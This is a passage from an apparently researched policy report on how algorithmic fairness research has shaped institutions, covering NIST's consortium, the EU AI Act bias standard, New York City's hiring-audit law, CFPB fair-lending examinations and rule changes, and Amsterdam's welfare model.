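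The research institute Data & Society runs the collaborative, which is a looser network. According to Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*, it has more than 500 members, including scholars and federal, state and local government officials. Its staff match officials with experts and work with state attorneys general, governors' offices and legislators. The state investigator with the video-interview complaint could ask them for someone who has studied such products.

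Of the study's four researchers, Charley Johnson used to lead the collaborative, according to Internet Policy Review's *Charley Johnson*, and Erie Meyer sits on its steering committee. Meyer, a former chief technologist of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes the difference that access to leading researchers made as "night and day". This account is useful because it comes from someone who has worked in government, but it isn't an independent evaluation, and the size of the network doesn't show how many decisions it has affected.

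Officials who rely on researchers they already know may also overlook a stranger who knows more, and agencies that borrow staff through personal contacts can make the same mistake. Clear published summaries don't have this drawback because anyone can read them.

### The consortium's fairness work after 2025

In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement. The old version had encouraged them to help find and correct discriminatory behaviour in models, for example by race, gender or age. The new one dropped fairness from the skills NIST wanted and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". A month later Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive against such bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

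The new sense of "bias" has little to do with unequal treatment of groups. A July 2025 executive order targeted chatbots that promote ideas such as diversity, equity and inclusion, according to WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*.

Outsiders can't tell how much fairness work the change ended because, as FedScoop pointed out, NIST had never published any record of the consortium's meetings, goals or results. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, refocused it on measurement, innovation and adoption, and announced six task groups.

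None of the six is mainly about differences between demographic groups. Even the one with "bias" in its name, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, is meant to help intelligence analysts use language models. It will work with the intelligence agencies' research arm on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.

Two of the other groups could still be useful for fairness. One will write templates for documenting models and datasets, similar to the cards that New York's task force had to abandon. These templates could include a field for results by race or sex. The other group will draft standards for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. This is close to the question of whether hiring tools work at all, which Narayanan thinks bias audits have drawn attention away from.

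The new agreement makes it hard for members to tell the public how the consortium's work is going. They may describe the consortium only in a set paragraph, and NIST warns that it will "take appropriate action" over statements that go further. NIST also asks members to submit opinion articles for clearance before publication. This presumably covers only articles connected with the consortium, but a researcher who thought the templates should include race would have to argue for it mostly in private. NIST expected the work to resume in earnest in August 2026.

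### Fairness research rewritten as proposals

The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy organisation, runs "policy sprints" on its own initiative, bringing in experts for a short period to turn what they know into proposals. Its *Americans Would Trust AI More If Fairness Was Guaranteed* (2026) introduces ten memos from one such sprint, which the Kapor Foundation supported.

The essay that frames them, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026), starts with well-known findings: a healthcare algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, facial recognition works worse on darker-skinned people, and 85% of a Michigan system's unemployment fraud determinations were wrong. It then turns to what governments can do in four areas: their own use of AI, public engagement, rules for particular sectors, and legal remedies.

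Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari want governments to use their purchasing power to demand transparency and fairness from vendors. Anna Lenhart proposes "Decision Subject Representatives", who would give the people affected by a high-stakes system a formal role in how organisations govern it. Gaurav Laroia and Charlotte Slaiman want enforcers to seek more than fines in settlements.

These proposals meet more of Weiss's conditions for instrumental use than a new metric does. A purchasing officer already has the authority to set contract terms, and each contract is a definite decision with a date. Green would probably approve, because the proposals deal with institutions as well as models. But the field's technical core is largely missing, since the summaries of the ten memos don't mention any fairness metrics. A purchasing officer who demands "fairness" from a hiring vendor would still need to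 specify whether to compare all applicants or only the qualified ones.

The memos also use the word "fairness" very broadly. One is about agreements between data-centre developers and local communities, which is a question of fairness in the ordinary sense but not of how an algorithm treats different groups. The memos are only six months old, so it is too early to judge them by what governments have adopted.

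### Generating evidence, synthesising it and agreeing on it

An official who receives two conflicting memos needs to know what the research as a whole supports. Bommasani distinguishes three tasks: generating evidence by running studies, synthesising it by gathering and weighing many studies, and forming a consensus, in which experts reach general agreement based on accumulated evidence. AI has plenty of new studies (NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025) but few respected syntheses and, in Bommasani's view, no real process for forming a consensus.

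Bommasani takes as a model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. The panel aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The authors decide by consensus rather than by vote. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms, each standing for a range of probabilities, and the report can record dissent. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

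Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS could try something similar, with a year-round working group, a track for papers that help to settle disagreements, and debates with surveys before and after. Bommasani prefers NeurIPS to FAccT because it draws people from more areas of AI and often has a higher reputation. That argument is reasonable for a question about computing power but much weaker for fairness, where a panel would need the lawyers and social scientists who go to FAccT.

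### What a fairness panel could settle

Disputes over fairness concern values as well as facts, and evidence cannot settle disagreements about values. Bommasani partly avoids this problem by choosing topics that depend heavily on expertise, such as which tests of a model to trust, and leaving out ideological ones, such as whether now is a good time to regulate AI. This separation is harder in fairness research because a single question often involves both expertise and ideology.

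In the hiring example, a panel could still confirm that separation and sufficiency conflict, and that the gap among only 300 applicants could be chance. It could also warn regulators against recommending any method as the fairest in general, given what Simson and colleagues found about data preparation. But it couldn't say which gap matters more, or whether a credit score is a legitimate reason to turn down a tenant, only what follows from each choice.

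Even that would help officials, who now often hear about a metric from someone who wants them to adopt it. But a panel that reported error rates could not avoid value judgments entirely, because it would have to accept somebody's measure of who is qualified.

The climate panel's critics have also found that authors who need to agree tend to concentrate on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, and may play down extreme possibilities. A fairness panel would probably have the same problem. It could write at length about selection rates and very little about people who have no way to appeal, as in the Dutch welfare scandal, because rates are easier to agree on.

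### How international panels treat discrimination

The International AI Safety Report is the best synthesis available for AI policy, according to Bommasani, one of its 96 authors. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. Its authors can use preprints they judge good enough, which suits a field where research comes out so quickly.

The first full edition, published in January 2025, included a section on bias under risks from AI malfunctions. The second, published in February 2026, concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems and had no separate section on bias. Both editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They exclude narrow programs that rank job applicants or score tenants, although most of the court cases and complaints about algorithmic discrimination concern such programs.

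In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members are to summarize research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year, excluding military uses. Discrimination is one of many topics within that mandate, so how much the panel covers it depends on the members. Bommasani thought the panel's role might be in danger after President Trump's speech to the UN that September.

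### From the EU's AI Act to a standard on bias

Standards go further than panels because they tell companies what to do. The AI Act states its duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which reach companies in five steps:

1. **The duty.** Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, but the article sets no threshold.
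2. **The request.** In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the Act. It has amended the request since.
3. **The draft.** A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the text. National standards bodies then hold a public enquiry, in which each country has 12 weeks to comment and vote.
4. **Publication.** CEN and CENELEC publish the final text, normally after a second, formal vote.
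5. **Presumption of conformity.** If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets whichever duties the standard covers.

Companies don't have to use the standard, but most probably will, because a company that uses its own method has to show that the method is good enough. Developers of hiring software also normally check their own conformity, without an outside inspector, so the committee's text will in practice determine much of what they do about bias.

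The presumption applies only to the AI Act. A rejected applicant could still bring a claim under EU equality law, and a judge could find that the software indirectly discriminated even though it fully complied with the standard.

### Who writes the standard

National standards bodies nominate the committee's experts, whose employers usually pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members in early 2025 and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies. Companies know how developers build these systems, which matters because a standard that no developer could apply would be useless, but they also have an interest in a standard that is cheap to meet.

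Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that another 17 organisations have partner or liaison status. They can comment during the enquiry, but only countries vote. The 17 include the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the consumer group ANEC, and Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies. Equinet's members handle complaints much like the one about the video interview, so they know better than most engineers what an enforcer has to prove.

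A university researcher can join standards work through a national body, but the work takes years and promotion committees tend to treat it as service. Standards bodies also sell their documents, including drafts, so even reading them can cost money. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in releasing four harmonised standards, mostly on toys, because such standards form part of EU law, but the ruling does not give access to drafts.

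Transparency was still a problem in November 2026, when the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to act on it (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, questions, more basically, whether standards bodies have the ability or legitimacy to deal with fundamental rights. Once engineers agree on the size of a plug, anyone can measure one, but whether a gap between men and women is justified depends on the job, and EU courts have not set a threshold. If the committee sets one, it will decide a question the courts left open, but otherwise companies will have a procedure to follow and still not know how large a gap is too large.

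### The bias standard in late 2026

The bias standard, prEN 18283, is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of the work to November 2024 and the current draft to November 2026. The draft covers bias in any data that developers use to build or assess a system, and bias from design choices in the algorithm.

The document's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", meaning the companies that develop and use the system. If the retailer's specification asks for people who resemble its best-rated staff, software that finds them would be doing what both companies wanted even if the ratings were biased. This is the bias-preserving result that Wachter and colleagues warned about. The scope also refers to the AI Act, which addresses unlawful discrimination whether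 or not a company wants it, so the detailed requirements may deal with the problem.

Companies already have other documents to work from. CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) is a European edition of a 2021 international technical report on measuring bias. Its metrics include equality of opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in a conference paper about five years before the international report, a clear case of fairness research entering the standards system. But the report only describes metrics, and neither it nor a later technical specification on treating bias gives a company the presumption of conformity. ETSI, a third European standards organisation, has also published 18 metrics for data quality, and tests of them on real datasets found gender bias (Markovic, 2026, *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*).

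The committee fell so far behind that its parent organisations changed the procedure. In October 2025 they told it to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active, and allowed it to skip the formal vote if a draft did well in the enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). The law firm CMS lists datasets and bias among the subjects of the fast-tracked drafts, and reports critics' objection that smaller drafting groups weaken the principle of consensus.

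Skipping the vote matters most to outsiders. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the committee does so, it will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If an equality body pointed out a serious flaw in the bias draft, companies could still rely on the flawed version in the meantime. By contrast, a US agency that ignored a significant comment would risk losing in court.

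The first AI standard to complete the route covers quality management. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows formal approval in June 2026 and publication in August. The Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026)), just under a year after the enquiry opened. If the enquiry on the bias draft began in November 2026 and the remaining steps take as long, companies will get the presumption in about November 2027.

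The duties for hiring software start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, partly because the standards weren't ready. High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices has until August 2028. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the postponement did not change the data duties. So if the bias standard is late again, developers will still have to examine their data, but without an agreed method. The Commission could write its own specifications in place of the standard.

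### NIST's voluntary guidance

The United States has no equivalent route. NIST publishes only voluntary guidance. Its main document on bias, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), divides bias into systemic bias from institutions and history, statistical bias from data and models, and human bias in how people build systems and interpret results. Its general AI risk framework, from 2023, lists "fair, with harmful bias managed" among the features of a trustworthy system. It recommends that organisations evaluate bias and record the results, but it doesn't set a threshold for acceptable bias either.

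As written, the framework is closer to sociotechnical research than the European draft, whose scope is mostly data and algorithms. A company that followed the framework carefully would examine its supervisors' ratings and how recruiters use the scores. But a company can also adopt it, do very little and say that it is managing risk. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that this style of risk management suits the workflows and technical staff of large technology companies and doesn't reduce harm enough.

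Voluntary guidance is also easier to change than a European standard, which needs the agreement of many countries. In July 2025 the White House was planning to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from federal AI guidelines, WBHM reported. Such an edit could also have legal effects, because some state laws refer to NIST's work. Texas, for example, offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own internal review, provided they substantially follow the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. If the federal government rewrites that guidance, the conditions for the defence change without a vote in the Texas legislature.

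## What happened when fairness research entered hiring and lending rules

A company that follows NIST's guidance decides for itself what to measure. New York City limited that discretion in 2021 by requiring employers to publish a specific comparison of how their hiring software treats different groups. Federal credit examiners later used debiasing methods to build fairer versions of lenders' models, but neither effort has gone as its supporters hoped.

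### How New York City chose its calculation

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools" for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

The statute required auditors to assess disparate impact by race and sex but gave no formula. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mainly licenses businesses and enforces rules such as paid sick leave, had to supply one. It chose the impact ratio from the federal four-fifths guideline.

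This was a practical choice. An auditor needs to know only who applied, who got through and which group each person belonged to. Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity metric would also have required a record of which rejected applicants were qualified, and nobody has one. Employers' lawyers already knew the ratio, and so did some researchers. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Christo Wilson and colleagues had checked whether the hiring company pymetrics kept its models within the four-fifths rule. (Half of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics.)

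The formula came from a 1978 enforcement guideline, not from fairness research, which mainly contributed the belief that hiring software needed an audit at all.

Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The department's first draft, in September 2022, compared the groups' average scores, which a few extreme scores can distort. After the first round of comments, the department switched to comparing the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

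An audit at the median can also miss a gap at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose software scores 400 men and 200 women, and 210 of the men (52.5%) and 90 of the women (45%) score above the median. The published ratio would be 0.45 / 0.525, or 0.86. But if the company interviews only the 164 highest scorers, these could still be the 120 men and 44 women from the earlier hiring example, with a ratio of 0.73.

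The rules also set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. But that figure could help a rejected applicant sue, which gives employers with poor results a good reason not to publish them.

### What changed in consultation

The department took two rounds of comments before it issued final rules in April 2023. In the second round, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described the law as making employers account for "how their systems behave toward the actual population of job seekers". The final rules only partly require this. They let employers rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, and they allow test data where there isn't enough historical data. Pooling helps a firm with forty applicants, but the result may be weak evidence of how the tool treats that firm's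 own applicants.

Civil rights groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that the law left out disability and age. The department could hardly add them to the required calculation, because the council had already chosen the categories.

One part of the final rules does resemble newer research. Auditors must compare combinations of race and sex, such as Black women and white men, as well as each characteristic separately. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown why this matters in *Gender Shades* (2018), which found that commercial systems that classify faces by gender made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women.

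But combining categories produces small groups, and the rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 600 applicants, that means any group of fewer than 12. The auditor has to justify the omission and report the numbers, but Native American applicants could easily be left out of the published ratios, much as they were left out of the COMPAS studies that Simson and colleagues examined.

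The rules also left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An audit can also exclude data from particular periods if the summary discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their firm, Eticas, collected audits made under the law and built software to automate them. They report problems with the reliability of the data, the choice of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself. They sell audits, so they have an interest in more demanding ones, but they also know what auditors receive from clients.

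### Which tools count

The statute covers a tool only if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the final rules, an employer does this by relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other single criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The first draft of the rules also covered tools used to modify such a conclusion, but the second draft dropped this.

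The law doesn't cover a retailer that gives equal weight to a video-interview score and a manager's rating, because the score doesn't outweigh the rating. It also doesn't cover a retailer that weights the score at 40% and the rating at 60%, even if the score decides most of the close cases.

New York's earlier task force worried for months that a broad definition would cover spreadsheets. The narrow definition avoids that problem but creates a worse one, because an employer can decide that the law doesn't apply to it without telling anyone. Usually only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give a score.

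In *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the audits and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. They attributed the narrower definition partly to industry lobbying. Auditors struggled to get data from vendors and employers, and disagreed widely about who should count as an auditor. These findings help explain why so few audits became public, though 16 interviews are too few to establish how common each problem was.

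### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The 95% of employers were not necessarily all breaking the law, because some probably used no such software and others may have used it in ways that fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these employers from one that ignored the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The finding is better evidence of how the city designed the law than of how many employers obeyed it.

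The published audits are poor evidence about hiring software in general. Nearly all their ratios were above 0.8, which might mean that the tools were fair by that measure, but an employer that received a bad result could change its tool, or give the score less weight and decide that it no longer had to publish.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors faced the same uncertainty over which companies the law covered, but a difference of 17 to 1 on the same companies is too large for that uncertainty alone to explain.

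DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. The announcement of the audit, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants also can't report software they don't know about.

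The department has promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city had chosen a formula that any auditor could calculate, but it didn't know who was supposed to calculate it. More active inspections would help, but they would not change the definition or require employers to act on a bad ratio.

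### Who must look for a better model

In lending, the most useful idea from research was the less discriminatory alternative, another model that serves the lender equally well but produces a smaller gap between groups. Lawyers had argued for decades about who has to find one.

In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) trace the argument over who must prove whether an acceptable alternative exists back to the years after *Griggs*. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, a federal appeals court held that a company defending a harmful practice had to show there was no acceptable alternative, and other courts followed. In 1975 the Supreme Court suggested in passing that the worker should point to an alternative, and this became the usual rule. In 1989 the Court made the worker's task much harder. Congress responded in 1991 by restoring the law on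 alternatives as it had stood the day before the 1989 ruling, but that law had also been unclear.

Credit law was also unsettled. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and since 1977 a rule called Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. In December 1994 the Federal Reserve proposed a sentence stating that a credit-scoring system with a disparate impact was lawful only if no less discriminatory alternative was available. It deleted the sentence six months later, after commenters uniformly expressed concern about the standard of proof.

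Courts and agencies also have not settled how good an alternative must be. Some have asked for one that is "equally effective," others for one that is only comparably effective, and some have accepted one that costs the company a little. A small drop in accuracy could therefore decide a case.

### Equally accurate models

Computer scientists changed the debate by showing that equally accurate models can treat groups differently, because each model is wrong about different people. Black and colleagues argue that if fairer models with the same accuracy are common, the legal question should be what the lender did to find one. A rejected applicant lacks the data and modelling software to search for one, whereas the lender's developers already compare many versions before choosing and could compare the gap in approval rates between groups at the same time. Under this proposal, a lender would have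 to show that it had made a reasonable search before it could call its model necessary, and an applicant could still offer an alternative that the lender had missed.

The proposal has weaknesses, several of which Black and colleagues acknowledge. A very accurate model leaves little room for improvement, a search costs money, and nobody knows in advance which changes will reduce the gap most. A lender could also define "performance" so narrowly that no alternative qualifies. Black and colleagues would therefore require the lender to justify its definition too.

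Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to decide on loans, had agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. By trying different combinations of the model's existing inputs, it then found versions that reduced the gap and performed comparably. But in its final report, in March 2024, the monitor wrote that it and Upstart could not agree whether an alternative was accurate enough to count as "equally effective", a term whose meaning had long been disputed.

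Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun proposed a more exact search in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). They limited how often the new model could wrongly approve or wrongly reject people, then used an optimisation program to find the smallest gap between groups within those limits. The method works for models that add up weighted points, like a traditional credit score, and measures everything on one fixed dataset.

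*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains why it is risky to compare models on a fixed dataset. A rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and then approves every new applicant, has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but no bank could use it. Real models can memorise their data in less obvious ways, so a plaintiff can nearly always produce one that looks better than the lender's.

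They would therefore count a model as a less discriminatory alternative only if a court could reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate in future and to have a significantly smaller gap between groups. A judge would have to consider, for example, whether a plaintiff's complicated neural network outperformed the bank's simple formula only because it fit quirks in the old records.

Suppose two models look identical before launch, a bank picks one at random, and a year of applications shows that the other would have produced a smaller gap. The bank should probably switch, but it is hard to say that it did anything wrong. Laufer and colleagues leave courts to decide whether the purpose is to judge past conduct or improve future decisions.

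### How much room there is

Companies often reply that a smaller gap must cost them accuracy. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this is true, and their result is easy to apply to the hiring example. They score a model by the share of qualified people it selects minus the share of unqualified people it selects (they also allow the second share to count for more or less). The company's software selected 143 of 220 qualified applicants and 21 of 380 unqualified ones:

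143/220 − 21/380 ≈ 0.59

Perfect software would score 1, but it would select 40% of the men and 30% of the women. The cheapest way to remove that gap is to add 20 unqualified women, which brings the women's rate up to 40% and reduces the score to:

1 − 20/380 ≈ 0.95

A company therefore can't argue that equal selection rates necessarily leave it worse off unless its software already scores above 0.95, so the argument fails at 0.59.

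This doesn't prove a better model is available, because the calculation uses perfect knowledge of who is qualified. Finding one can also be hard, since Laufer and colleagues proved that no known method can efficiently determine in every case whether one exists. But they also found that a company with full information could efficiently get very close to the best model, so the difficulty would not excuse it for never looking.

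The researchers then tried a crude search on the Adult census dataset. They retrained the same kind of model up to 100 times on random resamples of the data, chose the version with the smallest gap between groups on a separate set of people, and tested it on a third set. On average, the gap shrank as they tried more versions, with no loss of performance. The chosen version was often not the one that did best on the final test, so a developer could search in good faith and still miss the best one. Adult is overused in the field and doesn't record loans, so the work at Upstart is better evidence about lending.

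### What the credit examiners did

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises large lenders, had begun to take up the idea of searching for less discriminatory alternatives. One of its officials said in a speech that rigorous searches were "a critical component of fair lending compliance management", although Black and colleagues pointed out that the speech was not formal guidance. In a comment on AI in finance, the CFPB (2025) wrote that good testing should include both finding and using these alternatives.

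The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes how teams of examiners, lawyers, economists and technologists reviewed the models that credit card lenders used to approve applicants and set prices. The teams found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones, and some of the scoring models had contributed to the disparities.

The examiners then used open-source debiasing software to build their own alternative models. They kept each lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm, so the lender could not object that the alternative was designed for a different business. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well.

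The examiners left the choice of model to the lenders but told them to run their own searches for alternatives, write down the business need each model served, measure how an alternative affected it and record the reasons for their choice. Some car lenders' models had more than a thousand inputs, and the lenders had kept inputs that might reveal race or sex without checking how much they added to accuracy. The examiners told them to review the inputs before using them. The card lenders had started to comply by the time the CFPB published its account.

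Few other episodes come so close to instrumental use of fairness research. The examiners had a specific decision to make, the lenders' data, staff who could run the software, and a legal concept that determined how they should act on the result. New York's department had a formula but lacked most of these things.

The CFPB gave no figures, however, for how far the disparities fell or how "comparable" the accuracy was. It also referred to institutions in the plural even where a finding might involve only one, to protect the lenders' identities. No court tested the results. The instructions depended on the agency's view that credit law covers disparate impact, and the agency changed that view within months.

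### The 2025 order and the 2026 rule

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability wherever possible. The order says the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" whenever groups have different outcomes. It says that businesses then have to consider race to protect themselves, in violation of the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that the doctrine makes employers afraid to use honest tests of ability.

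Agencies were to give such cases low priority immediately. The CFPB and other agencies had 45 days to review pending proceedings and 90 days to review existing court-enforced settlements.

The claim about a presumption is exaggerated. A defendant can justify its practice, and Chien and colleagues' list of 15 actions over algorithms includes no final ruling that a disparate impact was unlawful. The worry about race-conscious choices is harder to dismiss, because a lender that picks the model with the smallest racial gap has taken race into account, even if the alternatives were no more accurate.

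In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove the effects test from Regulation B. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency gave the public about a month to respond, received roughly 64,500 comments, and in April 2026 adopted the rule as proposed. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the CFPB acknowledged that most commenters, including some state attorneys general and members of Congress, opposed the proposal.

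The CFPB based its argument on the wording of the credit statute. The Supreme Court had accepted disparate-impact claims under the housing and age-discrimination laws because these contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, which the CFPB reads as referring to the lender's intent. Research showing that fairer models are easy to find doesn't address what that phrase means.

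Supporters see this as a return to the law as Congress wrote it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026), written from the industry's legal side, called the rule "thoughtful and disciplined" and important for algorithmic lending. The CFPB also expects the rule to lower compliance costs, and lenders may pass some of the savings on to customers. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) records that the CFPB had no data to estimate lenders' savings and acknowledged that other consumers may have weaker legal protection or more trouble getting credit.

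### The critics' case

Two non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued over the rule in May 2026 along with two companies. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) identifies the companies as BLDS, which does statistical analysis for banks and government bodies, and the software developer SolasAI. SolasAI sells tools for finding less discriminatory models, so the rule threatens its business as well as the policy it supports. The plaintiffs argue that the statute permits disparate-impact claims and that the CFPB had no authority to abolish them. Lisa Rice, the alliance's president, called the rule "the deliberate dismantling of 50 years of legal jurisprudence" in Good Morning America's *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing federal rule*.

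The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers brought another suit on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out their case that discrimination continues, sometimes in new forms in AI-based products. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, and cites evidence that lenders in 2023 still refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Critics also respond to the order's claim that any difference in outcomes creates liability, stressing that the effects test applied only to practices without a legitimate business justification.

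The alliance and its co-plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and remains in force while the courts decide. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, that an appeal is likely, and that the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB. The courts no longer have to defer to the agency's reading, and existing appeals rulings don't settle the question. The comments that the CFPB rejected may still matter, since the judge will decide mainly on the agency's record.

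Lenders can still use the research methods. The CFPB has said that lenders may continue to monitor outcomes by group, and Husch Blackwell advises them to keep testing because mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. But federal examiners will no longer build better credit card models and ask lenders why they aren't using something similar.

Outsiders will also have less data on small-business lending. In May 2026 the CFPB removed loan prices, reasons for refusal and detailed racial categories from the records it plans to collect, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*.

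### States that kept or extended the rules

Many states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, still allow claims based on effects. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included failing to test its AI lending models for disparate impact. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's anti-bias testing relevant to its defence.

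New Jersey went furthest in putting the burden on companies. In December 2025 it adopted a disparate-impact regulation covering jobs, housing, home lending and other fields. The industry describes it as the first to fully spell out disparate-impact liability under the state's Law Against Discrimination. According to the complaint described in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), a business in housing or home lending must prove that there was no less discriminatory way to reach its goal. This requirement is close to the *Lorillard* rule and stricter than the reasonable search that Black and colleagues proposed.

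The Mortgage Bankers Association sued over New Jersey's rule in September 2026. It says the rule lets people rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and does not require them to show that a gap is large or statistically significant. It argues that lenders can protect themselves only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. The objection about significance is strong for small lenders, whose gaps may well be due to chance. The association also says its members must now pay to check their pricing and lending models for uneven results, which New Jersey presumably intended.

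The association sued before any judge had ruled. The 2025 executive order also directed the attorney general to look for ways federal law might override such state rules, so lenders in New Jersey can't be sure which duties will last.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had political support, money and access to its own data when it tried to build a fair system for detecting welfare fraud. Its Smart Check model used 15 pieces of information to select benefit applications for investigation, and an employee then checked the result, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register at Overheid.nl. Officials knew how the national benefits scandal had ended and chose a model whose workings staff could inspect.

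The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the model unfairly flagged migrants and men in early tests, and that the city responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. The city then tried the revised model on live applications between April and July 2023, but dropped the system after it showed bias against Dutch nationals and women instead.

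The Pulitzer Center, which supported an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, says the pilot showed that the model was neither fair nor effective. The journalists could examine the model closely because the city released several versions of it, along with data on how it had assessed real applicants.

Two problems could explain the change of direction. Reweighting corrects a model for the people in the old records, and new applicants may differ from them. The old records may also have been misleading, since a city has the most information about the people its staff chose to investigate. Laufer and colleagues warn of the same two problems in lending.

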